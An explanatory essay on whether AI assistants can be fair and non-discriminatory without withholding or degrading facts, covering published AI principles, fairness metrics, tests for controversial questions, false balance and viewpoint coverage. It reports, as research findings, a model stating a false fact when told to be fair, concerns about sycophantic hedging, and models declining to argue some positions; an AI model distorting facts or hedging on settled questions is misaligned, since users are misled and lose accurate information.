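# Fairness, inclusiveness and non-discrimination in AI assistants' answers, and whether they can be had without withholding or degrading facts

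## What fairness, inclusiveness and non-discrimination ask of an AI assistant's answers

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a generative AI system that answers questions in conversation. People ask assistants about medicines, tenancy law, religion and elections, and governments and developers want assistants to answer fairly. Three goals recur in their published principles. Fairness means that a system treats like cases alike and puts nobody at an unjustified disadvantage. Non-discrimination means that it treats nobody worse on grounds such as race, sex, religion or disability. Inclusiveness means that it works for everyone, including people whom earlier technology served badly.

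Fairness, inclusiveness and non-discrimination overlap, and they can conflict with giving good information. Facts about people and politics are often unwelcome to someone, and the easiest way for an assistant to offend nobody is to say less or be vague. Whether an assistant can be fair without doing this depends on what fairness requires of an answer, and most of the published principles were written about something other than answers.

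### Where the goals come from

A High-Level Expert Group wrote the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (spring 2019), one of the founding texts, after a public consultation. Under one of the guidelines' seven requirements, "diversity, non-discrimination and fairness", developers should avoid unfair bias, make systems accessible regardless of disability and involve the people affected. In *Recital 27*, part of the EU AI Act's preamble, legislators explained the phrase as promoting equal access, gender equality and cultural diversity, and avoiding biases that Union or national law prohibits.

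The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* in 2019, a month after the guidelines. According to *Evolving with innovation*, the OECD's account of the 2024 revision, 47 jurisdictions back the principles. One principle lists non-discrimination, equality, diversity and fairness among its values. In May 2024, ministers revised the text with generative AI in mind and added to that principle a duty to address misinformation that AI amplifies, while respecting freedom of expression. The principle now covers both fairness and the quality of information, but it has no rule for cases where they conflict.

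UNESCO's member states followed in November 2021 with a recommendation that governments apply voluntarily. It calls for fairness, no discrimination of any kind, and attention to language groups and people with disabilities. It also calls on governments and developers to close knowledge divides within and between countries, which comes closer to addressing the content of answers than most such documents do.

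Fairness and inclusiveness are two of Microsoft's six AI principles. The company illustrates fairness with medical treatment, loan applications and employment, where people with similar symptoms, finances or qualifications should get consistent recommendations. It explains inclusiveness mostly as access, with examples such as screen readers, regional dialects and weak internet connections. These examples are sensible, but each concerns whether someone gets something, such as a loan, a job or a service that works. An assistant answering whether rent control lowers rents isn't deciding on anyone's application.

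### From loan decisions to free text

A lender's model takes a row of data about an applicant and returns approval or refusal, so researchers can measure its fairness by counting outcomes. Demographic parity holds when the model approves the same share of applicants in each group. Equalised odds holds when each group has the same approval rate among people who would repay, and likewise among people who would default. Calibration, in this two-outcome case, requires that approved applicants in each group repay equally often. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) points out that a lender generally cannot satisfy several of these criteria at once.

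*Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens* (2025) gives the general form. A system is fair between groups G′ and G″ when

|B(outputs for G′) − B(outputs for G″)| ≤ ε

where B is some statistic of the outputs and ε is the largest gap anyone will tolerate. For loans, B is the approval rate. For a 400-word explanation of inflation, nothing obvious plays that part. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024), in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, a study from OpenAI, make the same objection: parity measures apply only where a system makes a classification decision. One can of course supply a B, such as length, reading level, the number of correct facts or a score from another model. Each captures one feature of an answer, and two answers can match on it while telling their readers quite different things.

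Lenders often leave the sensitive attribute out of the data, but this works badly with text. Anthis and colleagues give the example of a sentence about Alice, who had an easy time on a trip to South America because she grew up in Portugal. If "a country" replaces "Portugal", the reader can no longer work out that she went to Brazil. Their example concerns training text, but an answer would lose the same information. A fact that is improper to use in one setting may also be essential in another. For example, a lender should ignore pregnancy, but a doctor should consider it when choosing a drug.

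No single step sets the rule for an assistant's answers, because developers build it in stages. They first train a model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. They then train it on sample conversations so that it follows instructions. Next, people compare or score answers, and a method called reinforcement learning shifts the model towards the kind they prefer. In some variants, such as constitutional AI, a model supplies the preferences instead. The company that offers the assistant writes a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions before a conversation begins, such as to stay neutral on elections. Because nobody can read millions of answers, developers also use other AI models, called graders, to score them. Any of these can bias an answer. The training text may hold more about some groups than others, the raters have their own political views, and a grader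 can miss a difference or report one that isn't there. Eloundou and colleagues found that their grader agreed closely with people about gender bias and less closely about racial bias.

Training can also reduce unfairness. Before reinforcement learning, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, answered the query "44:4" with a ratio of adults to infants when the user's name was Melissa, and with an answer about chromosomes when it was Anthony. The finished model gave both users the same answer, that 44 divided by 4 equals 11. One pair of examples is weak evidence because answers vary from run to run, but across the models and tasks that Eloundou and colleagues compared, biases were roughly three to twelve times smaller after reinforcement learning than before it.

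### Duties to askers, groups and viewpoints

An answer affects more people than the one who reads it. If Lakisha asks an assistant to draft a reference for Emily, who wants a job at Harvard, the draft also matters to Emily and Harvard (the example is again from Eloundou and colleagues). Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues argue more generally in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) that an assistant has to respond to competing claims from users, developers and society. When people talk about fairness in answers to questions, they mostly mean duties towards the person asking, the groups the answer describes, and the viewpoints on the question.

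An assistant should give the same quality of information to everyone who asks. Eloundou and colleagues call this first-person fairness, to distinguish it from third-person fairness, which concerns people whom a system ranks or judges. In their example of a breach, an assistant answers the same query by advising Mary to become a nurse and John to become a doctor. The wording can differ between people, as when an assistant explains a drug to a pharmacist and to a twelve-year-old, provided the explanations are equally accurate.

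Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, the company's rulebook for its own product teams, turns this duty into targets for each measure of performance, with a minimum level for all groups and a maximum gap between them. The minimum matters because it limits how much a team can worsen the better answers to close the gap.

The duty to the groups that an answer describes is to avoid stereotyping, demeaning or erasing them. Researchers call this representational harm, and *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) contrasts it with the misallocation of loans or jobs, which earlier work on predictive systems studied. Representational harm is hard to define. Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, distinguish what a system does in producing a sentence from the sentence's effect on people, and define stereotyping, demeaning and erasure on that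 basis. Microsoft's standard also includes a goal for this duty, though Microsoft admits that methods for reducing such harm lag behind those for equalising service.

A fair answer can describe groups differently where the facts about them differ. Compulsory military service in the United States has applied only to men, so an answer that says it has applied equally to men and women is wrong. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks (standard test sets) for language models and found that 32 treated any difference between groups as unfair. A developer who trains a model to score well on such tests has a reason to make it ignore real differences.

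The duty to viewpoints has the weakest basis in the published principles. A viewpoint here means a position on a question together with the reasons its holders give for it. Microsoft's standard has fairness goals for quality of service, for the allocation of things like finance and housing, and for the portrayal of groups, but none for viewpoints. The intergovernmental texts address viewpoints mainly through freedom of opinion and expression, though developers have begun to write their own rules for contested questions. People are owed equal treatment simply as people, but a viewpoint can be mistaken, and the space it deserves depends on the reasons and evidence behind it. Equal treatment therefore cannot be the default for viewpoints the way it is for users.

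An answer can meet one of these duties and fail another. Suppose that people ask an assistant whether immigration lowers wages.

- Every user gets the same figures and both main positions, but the answer portrays immigrants throughout as unskilled and a burden. The assistant has treated its users equally and failed the group it describes.
- The answer is respectful and covers both positions, but users with foreign-sounding names get a simplified version without the wage figures. It has done right by the group and wronged some of the people asking.
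- All users get the same respectful answer, and every statement in it is true, but it reports only the studies that found no effect. No user or group has a complaint on its own account, and one viewpoint has vanished.

### Withholding and degrading

Withholding means leaving a relevant fact out of an answer, or refusing to answer. Degrading means altering a fact, or stating it more vaguely or less accurately than the assistant could have.

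Suppose a user asks who is most at risk of sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder that is far more common among people of African descent than among people of northern European descent. An assistant that declines to discuss race and illness has refused. One that explains how the disease is inherited but never mentions ancestry has made a silent omission. If it says only that "rates differ between populations" when it could have said which populations, its answer is vague. If it says that "the disease affects every group equally", it has altered a fact. These failures are not equally bad for the user. A user can see a refusal and look elsewhere, and a careful reader will notice vagueness. But nothing in the answer reveals a silent omission, and an altered fact leaves the user worse informed than before they asked.

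Assistants do alter facts in this way. Wang and colleagues report that a 2024 version of Claude answered that military fitness requirements are the same for men and women. The model may have been unable to give the correct answer, in which case its answer was wrong but not degraded in the sense above. Another of their cases does show degradation. A model correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation, but when the researchers added an instruction to be fair, it answered that neither men nor women were. The model could give the correct answer, and the instruction caused it to give a false one.

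Newer models may have a similar weakness. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, on questions of value, such as whether to try to raise the number of Black Americans in university teaching. Of the five prompting methods they compared, telling the model to decide whether group membership mattered before answering was the best at recognising justified differences in 28 of 40 pairings of model and test. They infer that models can often recognise such differences but fall back on identical treatment because it is the easier rule. They left out factual questions because a wrong answer may show only that the model lacks the fact, so their result is suggestive at most about whether models degrade facts.

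But some withholding is unavoidable. A two-hundred-word answer on whether coffee is bad for you has room for perhaps ten facts from a research literature of thousands of studies. A longer answer can include more, but people stop reading and may miss the one warning that matters to them. Two careful, honest writers would pick different facts without either necessarily being unfair to anyone. An answer therefore can't be faulted merely for leaving out something relevant, only for which facts it left out and why.

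An assistant can fairly leave out a fact that bears only slightly on the question. The omission becomes unfair if the assistant would have included such a fact for a different user, about a different group, or in support of the other side. One way to test for this is to change the name, the group or the side and see whether the assistant then includes the fact. The test is fairly reliable for names, because a name rarely affects what is relevant. It is less reliable for groups, because the facts about them do differ, as with the military draft. It is least reliable for viewpoints, because one side may have more evidence, and an answer that gives that side more facts then reflects the state of the evidence. Anyone judging the answer has to know the state of the evidence before they can learn anything from the comparison.

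## Deciding when a question calls for several viewpoints

An assistant also needs to know the state of the evidence before it answers. If a parent asks whether the MMR vaccine causes autism, a good answer is no, followed by the reasons. That question is settled, meaning the evidence leaves only one answer that informed people can reasonably defend. If the same parent asks whether the state should make vaccination compulsory, a good answer sets out more than one viewpoint. That question is contested because informed people reasonably disagree about how to weigh liberty against public health. A question can also be contested because the evidence is unclear.

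Those two cases are easy, but developers also need rules for harder ones. Their published guidance mostly covers how a model should handle a contested question once it has recognised that the question is contested.

### The developers' rules

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document first published in 2024, sets out how the company's models should behave. Its chapter "Seek the truth together" covers contested questions. OpenAI wrote in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025), which announced a major revision, that a model should answer politically or culturally sensitive questions thoughtfully and without promoting an agenda. Objectivity is only the default, however. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* (2025), lists "Assume an objective point of view" among the rules that a user can override, so someone who wants only the case for rent control can ask for it.

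Under the February 2025 text, a model following this default should describe the significant views on a question and give them attention in proportion to their factual support. It should not treat a question such as whether slavery is wrong as debatable. Another rule, "Do not lie", also forbids "deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth", as quoted in The A.V. Club's *OpenAI may now choose to remain neutral in "morally wrong or offensive" situations* (2025). That is close to a ban on withholding in this report's sense, though it covers only deliberate and material omissions.

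The model still has to decide which views are significant and how much support each has. OpenAI ran into this problem when it asked members of the public to rank four possible answers to each prompt and had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to its Model Spec. It warned that the Spec is "inherently underspecified" and that the result would depend on which model did the ranking. Its example was the rule that a model should generally fulfil requests from any point on the opinion spectrum, which two models can interpret differently when answering the same question.

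In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic says its model Claude should ideally try to represent several perspectives where there is "a lack of empirical or moral consensus". *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which describes the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, uses nearly the same words. It also calls for Claude to be accurate and comprehensive on politically sensitive topics whether or not there is consensus, so a dispute does not justify leaving facts out. Businesses that build products on Claude may change these defaults.

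Whether an empirical consensus exists depends on whose views count. Gallup found in 2024 that 37% of Americans believed God created humans in their present form, but biologists are not divided in this way. If the whole public counts, human evolution lacks an empirical consensus and Claude should present creationism alongside it, which is surely not what Anthropic intends. Counting only informed people requires someone to say who they are.

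Anthropic has trained its models on character traits, one of which has Claude avoid strong partisan stances on issues where "reasonable people can disagree". That is a different condition from a lack of consensus. Another trait names topics on which Claude should discuss perspectives without taking sides, including abortion rights, gun control and immigration policies. But whole topics are too broad a basis for deciding when to do this. For example, there is strong evidence that a gun in the home raises the risk of suicide, and a model that learned to be reticent about all of gun control might hedge on that too.

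A third trait is that Claude tries to answer so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal. This works for abortion, but it works badly where a fact has become associated with one party, as human-caused warming has in the United States, because stating the fact plainly will sound partisan to some readers. Stray (2025) argues in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* that an assistant that never changed anyone's mind would have to hide facts. Anthropic calls Claude's traits experimental and revises them regularly.

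Microsoft may add a third set of rules. It has put a draft, the *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026), out for public consultation. The 37-page draft centres on human control of AI and should guide the company's models from 2027, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026).

### Tests of controversy from the philosophy of teaching

Teachers faced this problem long before AI assistants existed. A teacher can teach a settled question "directively", endorsing the correct answer, and a controversial one "nondirectively", staying neutral between the answers. Philosophers of education have argued for decades about how to tell the two kinds of question apart, and have mainly discussed a behavioural, an epistemic and a political test.

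Under the behavioural test, a question is controversial if people in fact disagree about it. Tes, a British magazine for teachers, describes this as perhaps the most common approach. Anyone can apply it by looking at a poll. But a small number of people deny that the Holocaust happened, and their denial doesn't make it a matter of opinion. The test could require more dissenters, but then a well-funded campaign could make a question controversial by recruiting them. The test can also treat a question as settled when most people are wrong about it. In a society where almost everyone accepted slavery, a teacher applying the test would have taught that slavery was right.

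Asking who disagrees helps in deciding whether a question calls for several viewpoints. The philosopher Emily Robertson, as summarised by the U.S. Intellectual History Blog, separates disputes between experts and a large part of the public from disputes solely among experts. The dispute over the safety of approved genetically modified food is roughly of the first kind, while arguments about how to interpret quantum mechanics are mostly of the second. A poll would find the food question more controversial, even though the physics question is the one the evidence leaves open.

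In a 2008 article, *What Should We Teach as Controversial?*, Michael Hand defended the epistemic test, which counts a question as controversial when people can hold conflicting views on it without any of those views being contrary to reason. Hand argues from the purpose of education, which he takes to be teaching people to think and act rationally. A teacher who presents a settled question as open misleads pupils about how strong the reasons are. This argument seems to carry over fairly well to assistants, because adults rely on them to report how strong the evidence is, even if they don't need them to form their characters.

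Hand applies the test to morality as well as to facts. In 2007 he argued that schools should not teach the moral standing of homosexuality as an open question, because the moral arguments against homosexuality fail. Many religious people would say that he misjudged those arguments, and the test offers no way to settle that disagreement. A developer who adopts the test for moral questions must be ready to tell millions of users that their considered view is contrary to reason. Sometimes that is right, as with slavery, but the more moral questions the developer settles this way, the more it depends on the quality of its own moral philosophy.

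Even on factual questions, philosophers disagree about how many reasonable views a body of evidence can support. Hand allows that it may support several. Tillson (2023), in *On Deciding the Aims and Content of Public Schooling*, sides with philosophers who deny this and holds that if two hypotheses explain all the data equally simply and well, the rational response is to believe neither. For Tillson, a school should try to match pupils' confidence in a claim to the evidence for it. An assistant built on this idea would report whether a claim is nearly certain, likely or as likely as not, and explain why, so it wouldn't need to classify every factual question as open or closed.

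Under the political test, a question is controversial if public values leave it open. These values are the commitments to freedom and equality on which a liberal democracy rests. They settle whether women should vote, but not whether to tax carbon. The test is attractive for an assistant that serves people of every faith and party because it needs no complete moral theory. However, public values can't settle factual questions, such as whether the climate is warming. The test also ties the answer to the values of liberal democracies, and assistants have many users in other kinds of states.

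Some political philosophers go further and apply a standard of acceptability to facts. Matthew Clayton and David Stevens hold that what schools teach must be acceptable to all politically reasonable citizens, those willing to cooperate with others as free and equal. Tillson points out that pupils may then miss well-supported beliefs that matter a great deal to them. People's freedom to set their own ends is valuable on this theory, and he replies that nobody can set their ends properly without the relevant facts. His reply seems even stronger for an AI assistant, because adults choose to ask it questions and presumably want to know the answers.

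| Question | Behavioural test | Epistemic test | Political test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are people warming the planet? | Open | Settled | Does not apply |
| Did Covid-19 begin with a laboratory accident? | Open | Open | Does not apply |
| Should women have the vote? | Settled where few object | Settled | Settled |
| Should a country tax carbon? | Open | Open | Open |

Hand's critics doubt that any single test is enough. Warnick and Smith, in *The Controversy Over Controversies* (2014), find the epistemic test too simple and argue for "soft-directive" teaching, in which a teacher can favour a position while leaving pupils room to reach another. Sætra, in *Teaching Controversial Issues* (2019), argues that nobody can fix a criterion in advance for every situation. A teacher who knows the class can manage without one. This is harder for a developer, which must train a model before the conversations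 happen, though it can train the model to weigh several considerations. In *Revisited* (2025), Hand replies to his critics that one of their main objections, which he calls the value worry, fails.

Tillson (2017), in *When to Teach for Belief*, gives a narrower defence, rejecting two of Hand's main arguments but keeping the test for "momentous" propositions, which in his later article are those that it is harmful to be wrong about. This is a sensible way for a developer to set priorities. Misjudging whether a vaccine question is settled can lead to deaths, while few people suffer if an assistant is too generous to the theory that someone else wrote Shakespeare's plays.

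For assistants, the epistemic test looks like the best of the three on factual questions, and disagreement among experts is evidence that a question is open. On value questions the political test is safer, because a developer can apply it without judging every moral argument. Hand would object to using different standards for facts and values. But a developer speaks to people who never chose it as a moral authority, so it has good reason to claim less authority over their values than over established facts.

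### False balance

False balance, which is presenting a settled question as if it were contested, often comes from good intentions. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026), a classification of bias in news writing, traces it to journalists who want audiences to form their own opinions and leave the facts for them to decide too. One of its examples is a commentator who accepted that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii but thought it fine for others to keep questioning it.

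The best-known study of the problem, Maxwell and Jules Boykoff's *Balance as Bias* (2004), examined 636 articles on global warming that four leading American newspapers published between 1988 and 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to the warming and the view that natural variation could explain it. About 35% presented both but stressed the human contribution. Climate scientists were far less divided than this coverage suggested, so readers who relied only on these newspapers would have overestimated the disagreement. The reporters had followed the normal professional rule of presenting both sides, and each quotation may have been accurate.

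*The Table of Media Bias Elements* cites an experiment by Barrera and colleagues (2020) as evidence that a false position can sway an audience even when a fact-check accompanies it. An assistant that explains a discredited theory at length and corrects it only in the last line could have the same effect. The assistant should explain what flat-earthers believe if a user asks about that, but it has no reason to mention them when the user only asks what shape the Earth is.

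Critics of OpenAI's first Model Spec expected assistants to produce false balance. In the discussion of *On OpenAI's Model Spec* (2024), they accused OpenAI of "bothsidesism" and of letting popular opinion decide what is true, and one proposed training models to separate facts from values. One worry is that a sycophantic model will say "scientists disagree" when a user sounds sceptical.

*Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested this worry on three models by varying how much scepticism about science the user expressed. None of the models shifted towards false balance, which a grader model scored from 0 to 3 and rated near zero at every level of scepticism. A finer measure, based on the wording of the answers, found a change in the opposite direction. Llama's use of language asserting the scientific consensus nearly tripled, from 0.066 to 0.185, while Mistral's answers barely changed. Hedging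 and false-balance phrases did not reliably increase.

These results are reassuring about false balance, at least for these models and this kind of pressure, but less so about equal treatment. The evidence is no stronger when a sceptic asks, and a user who raises a doubt is probably better served by an explanation than by more frequent reminders that scientists agree. The results are also of little help with questions whose status is uncertain, where insisting on a consensus may be a mistake.

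### Declaring a live dispute settled

The debate over the origin of Covid-19 shows how that error happens. In February 2020, 27 scientists signed a statement in *The Lancet* condemning any suggestion that the virus did not have a natural origin as a conspiracy theory. A year later Facebook began removing posts claiming that the virus was man-made. It stopped in May 2021, the same month that 18 scientists wrote in *Science* that an accidental release from a laboratory and a natural spillover from animals both remained viable explanations.

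More evidence has since emerged, but the dispute continues. Genetic samples from the Huanan market in Wuhan and the locations of early cases support a spillover from animals there. In January 2025 the CIA judged, with low confidence, that a research-related origin was more likely. In June 2025 an advisory group to the World Health Organization concluded that the available evidence favoured an animal spillover, but it could not rule out a laboratory accident, partly because China had not supplied data the group had requested.

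An assistant whose training text ended in mid-2020 would have had good reason to call the question settled, because the most vocal experts agreed and many of the dissenters were wrong about a great deal else. But there was no evidence that could rule out an accident. A developer who applied the epistemic test carefully, rather than counting published statements, would have asked for that evidence. Even a careful judgement can go out of date, so an assistant should check recent sources before it calls a question of this kind settled.

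Part of the confusion came from treating different claims about the virus's origin as one. The claim that someone built the virus as a weapon is much weaker than the claim that a researcher caught a natural virus in a laboratory, and US intelligence agencies agreed in 2021 that the virus was not a biological weapon. A good answer today would reject the weapon claim, treat accident and spillover as open, and say which the evidence favours and how strongly. It need not give the two equal space. Such an answer resembles Warnick and Smith's soft-directive teaching and follows Tillson's advice to match confidence to evidence.

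It is hard to say in general which error is worse. False balance about a vaccine can lead a parent to refuse it. But premature certainty is harder for users to detect, because the answer leaves out other views without saying so. It can also damage trust later, since people who learn that an assistant dismissed a reasonable hypothesis have some reason to doubt the assistant when it dismisses an unreasonable one.

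### A worked example: the carbon tax

Many questions mix settled and contested parts, which an assistant should address separately. One example is "Is a carbon tax the right answer to climate change?" An assistant that treats the whole question as contested may present the cause of the warming as open to debate, while one that treats it all as settled may present a choice about tax policy as if it followed from climate science.

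**Are people causing the warming?** This is settled, and the answer should be direct:

> Yes. Human activities, mainly burning coal, oil and gas, warmed the planet by about 1.1°C between the late nineteenth century and the 2010s. Volcanic eruptions and changes in the sun account for almost none of that warming. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews the research for governments, calls the human influence unequivocal.

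The answer mentions the sun's small effect, the fact a sceptic would most want to know about, without presenting a sceptical viewpoint. If a user asks about a particular objection, the assistant should answer it fully.

**How much would a carbon tax cut emissions?** Here the evidence is incomplete, and the disagreement is about a number:

> A carbon tax probably cuts emissions by a noticeable amount, but estimates vary widely. A 2024 review of 21 carbon-pricing schemes found cuts of roughly 5% to 21%, or 4% to 15% after correcting for weak results going unpublished. A 2021 review found that most schemes had cut emissions by no more than 2% a year. The effect depends on the price, on what people can switch to, and on what would have happened without the tax, which nobody can observe.

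Much of the apparent conflict between these reviews arises because one gives a yearly figure and the other a total. A cut of 2% a year adds up to about 13% after seven years. It would therefore be a mistake to present the reviews as two camps, and giving a range with the reasons for it is more useful than quoting one against the other.

**Should the country adopt one?** This is a choice between values, and several viewpoints are due:

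> It depends partly on what you think matters most. Supporters say that polluters should pay for the harm they cause, and that a tax lets people find the cheapest ways to cut emissions. Some opponents object that it falls hardest on people who have to drive or who live in badly insulated homes. Others accept the aim but prefer regulation or subsidies, or don't trust governments to return the money. In rich countries a carbon tax usually takes a larger share of income from poorer households, though paying the revenue back equally to everyone can leave most of them better off.

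The last sentence is factual. It is inconvenient for supporters who ignore the burden on the poor and for opponents who ignore the rebate, but an assistant that dropped it to avoid upsetting either side would be withholding a fact. Calling a question contested excuses the assistant only from picking a winner, so it should still report facts like this one.

Questions of fact and questions of value are rarely completely separate. Economists estimate the social cost of carbon, the damage done by one extra tonne of carbon dioxide, and governments use the figure to judge how high a carbon tax should be. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency put it at $120, $190 or $340 for a tonne emitted in 2020, depending on whether future harm is discounted at 2.5%, 2% or 1.5% a year. The choice of rate depends partly on how much people today owe to people not yet born. An assistant that quotes only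 the $190 makes part of that value choice for the user, so it should give the range and explain the discount rate.

### Who should decide what is settled

At present the developer decides, in effect, by writing the rules, choosing the training examples and approving the graders. Developers are uneasy about this. In *Our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says it does not want to adjudicate morality and is investing in ways for the public to give feedback on its rules. But developers can't really avoid deciding. A model has to answer the question about evolution somehow, and leaving the answer to the training text lets the people who wrote that text decide.

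Experts are the natural authority on facts. But the Covid case shows that a group of them can speak too soon, so a developer should give more weight to reviews that set out the evidence than to open letters. Experts have much less authority on values. A climatologist knows how much warming a tonne of carbon causes, but should have no more say than anyone else in who pays for it.

A measure of public opinion such as OpenAI's ranking exercise can show whether people accept how a model handles an emotive subject, but not whether a vaccine is safe. Public opinion also differs between countries, so a developer who follows each country's majority may tell users in one country that a minority's rights are beyond debate and users in another that they are open to debate.

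Users and businesses can already change some of how an assistant answers, since much of what OpenAI and Anthropic prescribe is a default. A user who asks for one side of an argument does little harm, because they know what they asked for. But a business can make answers one-sided without the user's knowledge. Anthropic lets companies that build on Claude configure it to reflect their own values, within its usage policy, and someone using the product may mistake a slanted answer for a neutral one. The obvious remedy is to require such businesses to disclose what they have done.

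Governments are poor judges of political questions because they have an interest in many of the answers, but they have begun to set conditions on the models they buy. Lawfare's *Scaling Laws* podcast reported that a US executive order bars federal agencies from buying models that fail to pursue objective truth. To apply the order, an official has to decide what the objective truth is.

*Political Neutrality in AI is Impossible*, a 2025 paper, proposes eight techniques for approximating neutrality, each with trade-offs. If no one can decide neutrally which questions call for several viewpoints, it is important that outsiders can see and challenge the decisions. A developer could publish a list of the questions on which it has trained a model to give a single answer, with the evidence for each answer and the date of its last review. If such a list had existed in 2020, critics could have pointed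 to the entry on the origin of Covid-19 and asked what evidence ruled out a laboratory accident.

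## Choosing the viewpoints and how much room each gets

After a developer decides that a question is contested, the assistant still has to choose which viewpoints to present and how many words to give each. People support or oppose a carbon tax for dozens of reasons, and an answer of normal length has room for perhaps four or five. Researchers have proposed two main standards for choosing. The goal of Overton pluralism is to include every reasonable viewpoint in one answer. The goal of maximum equal approval is to give the answer that opposing sides approve of as highly and as equally as possible. Both rest on the assumption that presenting several viewpoints is a way of treating people fairly, which is only partly true.

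### From several viewpoints to fairness

People shouldn't get worse help because of what they believe. An assistant that gave only the case for stricter gun laws would help supporters understand and defend their position, while opponents would have to look elsewhere for the same help.

How the assistant presents each view also matters. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites John Stuart Mill, who wanted people to engage with opposing views "in their most plausible and persuasive form". A summary that described opposition to abortion as a wish to control women would fail Mill's standard however long it was, because few opponents of abortion would recognise it as their own view.

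Stray and colleagues add a practical reason from research on conflict mediation. Mediators stay neutral so that both sides keep trusting them. Two sides that trust the same assistant can likewise get the same facts from it, but if each side has its own assistant, they may stop agreeing about the facts as well.

These are good reasons to include several viewpoints, but balancing opinions doesn't protect a group that one of them demeans. If a user asks whether a country should stop admitting Muslim immigrants, an answer could give supporters and opponents equal space, in words that each would endorse, and half of it might still describe Muslims as dangerous. A survey of how much each side approves of the answer could easily miss this problem, since Muslims may be few and may not all be on the same side. If 5% of one side belong to the demeaned group and give the answer an approval score of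 zero, while everyone else on that side gives it 0.70, the side's average is still 0.665.

An assistant can often avoid this by presenting the policy arguments, such as those about security checks or the pace of integration, without the insults. Some supporters will say they would put it differently. The insulted group then has the stronger claim, because a developer owes equal treatment to people, not viewpoints.

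Stray and colleagues discuss a related criticism, that treating two sides equally when one is much more powerful preserves the imbalance. They reply that equal approval gives a small side as much influence as a large one, that openly favouring the weaker side would drive the other away, and that people often dispute which side is weaker. I would be more convinced if every affected group counted as a side, but a survey of citizens about asylum, for example, leaves out asylum seekers.

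Someone must also list the viewpoints, and leaving this to the model has risks. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025), in *POW*, told more than two dozen models to write essays as people with extreme political positions, then mapped the positions that each model would argue for. Each covered between about 1% and 67% of the map, and most would not or could not argue for authoritarian positions. Many of these models are now old, and a developer may have good reasons to keep some positions out. But a model that can't argue for a view when told to is unlikely to summarise it well. Models also tended to overestimate how many distinct viewpoints a discussion contained in the tests for *PERSPECTRA* (2026), a benchmark built from arguments.

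### Overton pluralism

The Overton window is the range of opinions that a society treats as acceptable to voice. An answer is fully Overton-pluralistic if it includes every reasonable viewpoint in that range, so the definition of "reasonable" determines which views belong. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition from earlier work by Sorensen and colleagues, in which a viewpoint is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. The second condition is close to the behavioural test of controversy and would let creationism into an answer about human origins. It causes fewer problems on questions of value, which are the kind the paper studies.

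Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of research in this area, recommend scoring an answer on two measures. Let H be the set of viewpoints that people support and M the set of viewpoints in the model's answer. Then

coverage = |M ∩ H| / |H|

validity = |M ∩ H| / |M|

Coverage is the share of people's viewpoints that an answer includes, and validity is the share of the answer's viewpoints that people support. Suppose people support five viewpoints on a question, and an answer gives three of those plus one that nobody supports. Its coverage is 3/5, or 0.60, and its validity is 3/4, or 0.75.

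Coverage alone is misleading because a model can raise it by listing more viewpoints. An answer that listed all five viewpoints people hold, plus five that nobody holds, would have perfect coverage but a validity of only 0.50, and the reader couldn't tell which were which.

Both measures also depend on how someone divides opinions into viewpoints. Suppose an analyst splits one of the five viewpoints into two, making six, and scores the same answer again. If the answer left out the original viewpoint, its coverage falls from 0.60 to 0.50. If the answer included that viewpoint and covers both halves, its coverage rises to 0.67.

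### What happens when people judge coverage

Poole-Dayan and colleagues derived the list of viewpoints from people's votes instead of writing it themselves. They recruited 1,208 Americans and gave each three questions from a set of 60. For each question, participants wrote down their own view, voted on statements by other participants, and rated from 1 to 5 how well each of eight models' answers represented their view. The researchers grouped people who voted alike and treated each group as a viewpoint. They counted a viewpoint as covered if its group gave the answer an average rating of at least 4. A model's OvertonScore is its average coverage across the questions.

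The models averaged 0.39. Even an assistant credited with every viewpoint that any of the eight models covered would have scored only 0.69. An assistant that satisfied exactly one group on every question would have scored 0.17.

An answer may mention a group's view and still get a 3 because the mention was brief or lukewarm, so these scores don't show that the models left out 61% of viewpoints. The OvertonScore is a useful measure of whether people feel represented, but it has no counterpart to validity and does not check whether anything in the answer is true.

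The researchers also calculated a version of the score that weights each viewpoint by the number of people who hold it. On gun control they found six viewpoints, and about 61% of participants held the view that laws should be stricter to reduce violence. An answer that covered only this view and a mixed position held by 5% would cover two of the six viewpoints, scoring 0.33 unweighted but 0.66 weighted. Weighting therefore reduces the penalty for ignoring minority views. Yet the models did not do especially well on this version either, averaging 0.48, while an assistant that satisfied only the largest group on each question would have scored 0.52.

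Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that answers covering more viewpoints tended to seem less neutral. They compared their OvertonScore, which measures viewpoint coverage, with results from a separate study in which people judged whether answers favoured Democrats or Republicans. OvertonScore and neutrality had a correlation of −0.41. OpenAI's o4-mini had the highest OvertonScore on the shared questions and ranked second for slant in the other study.

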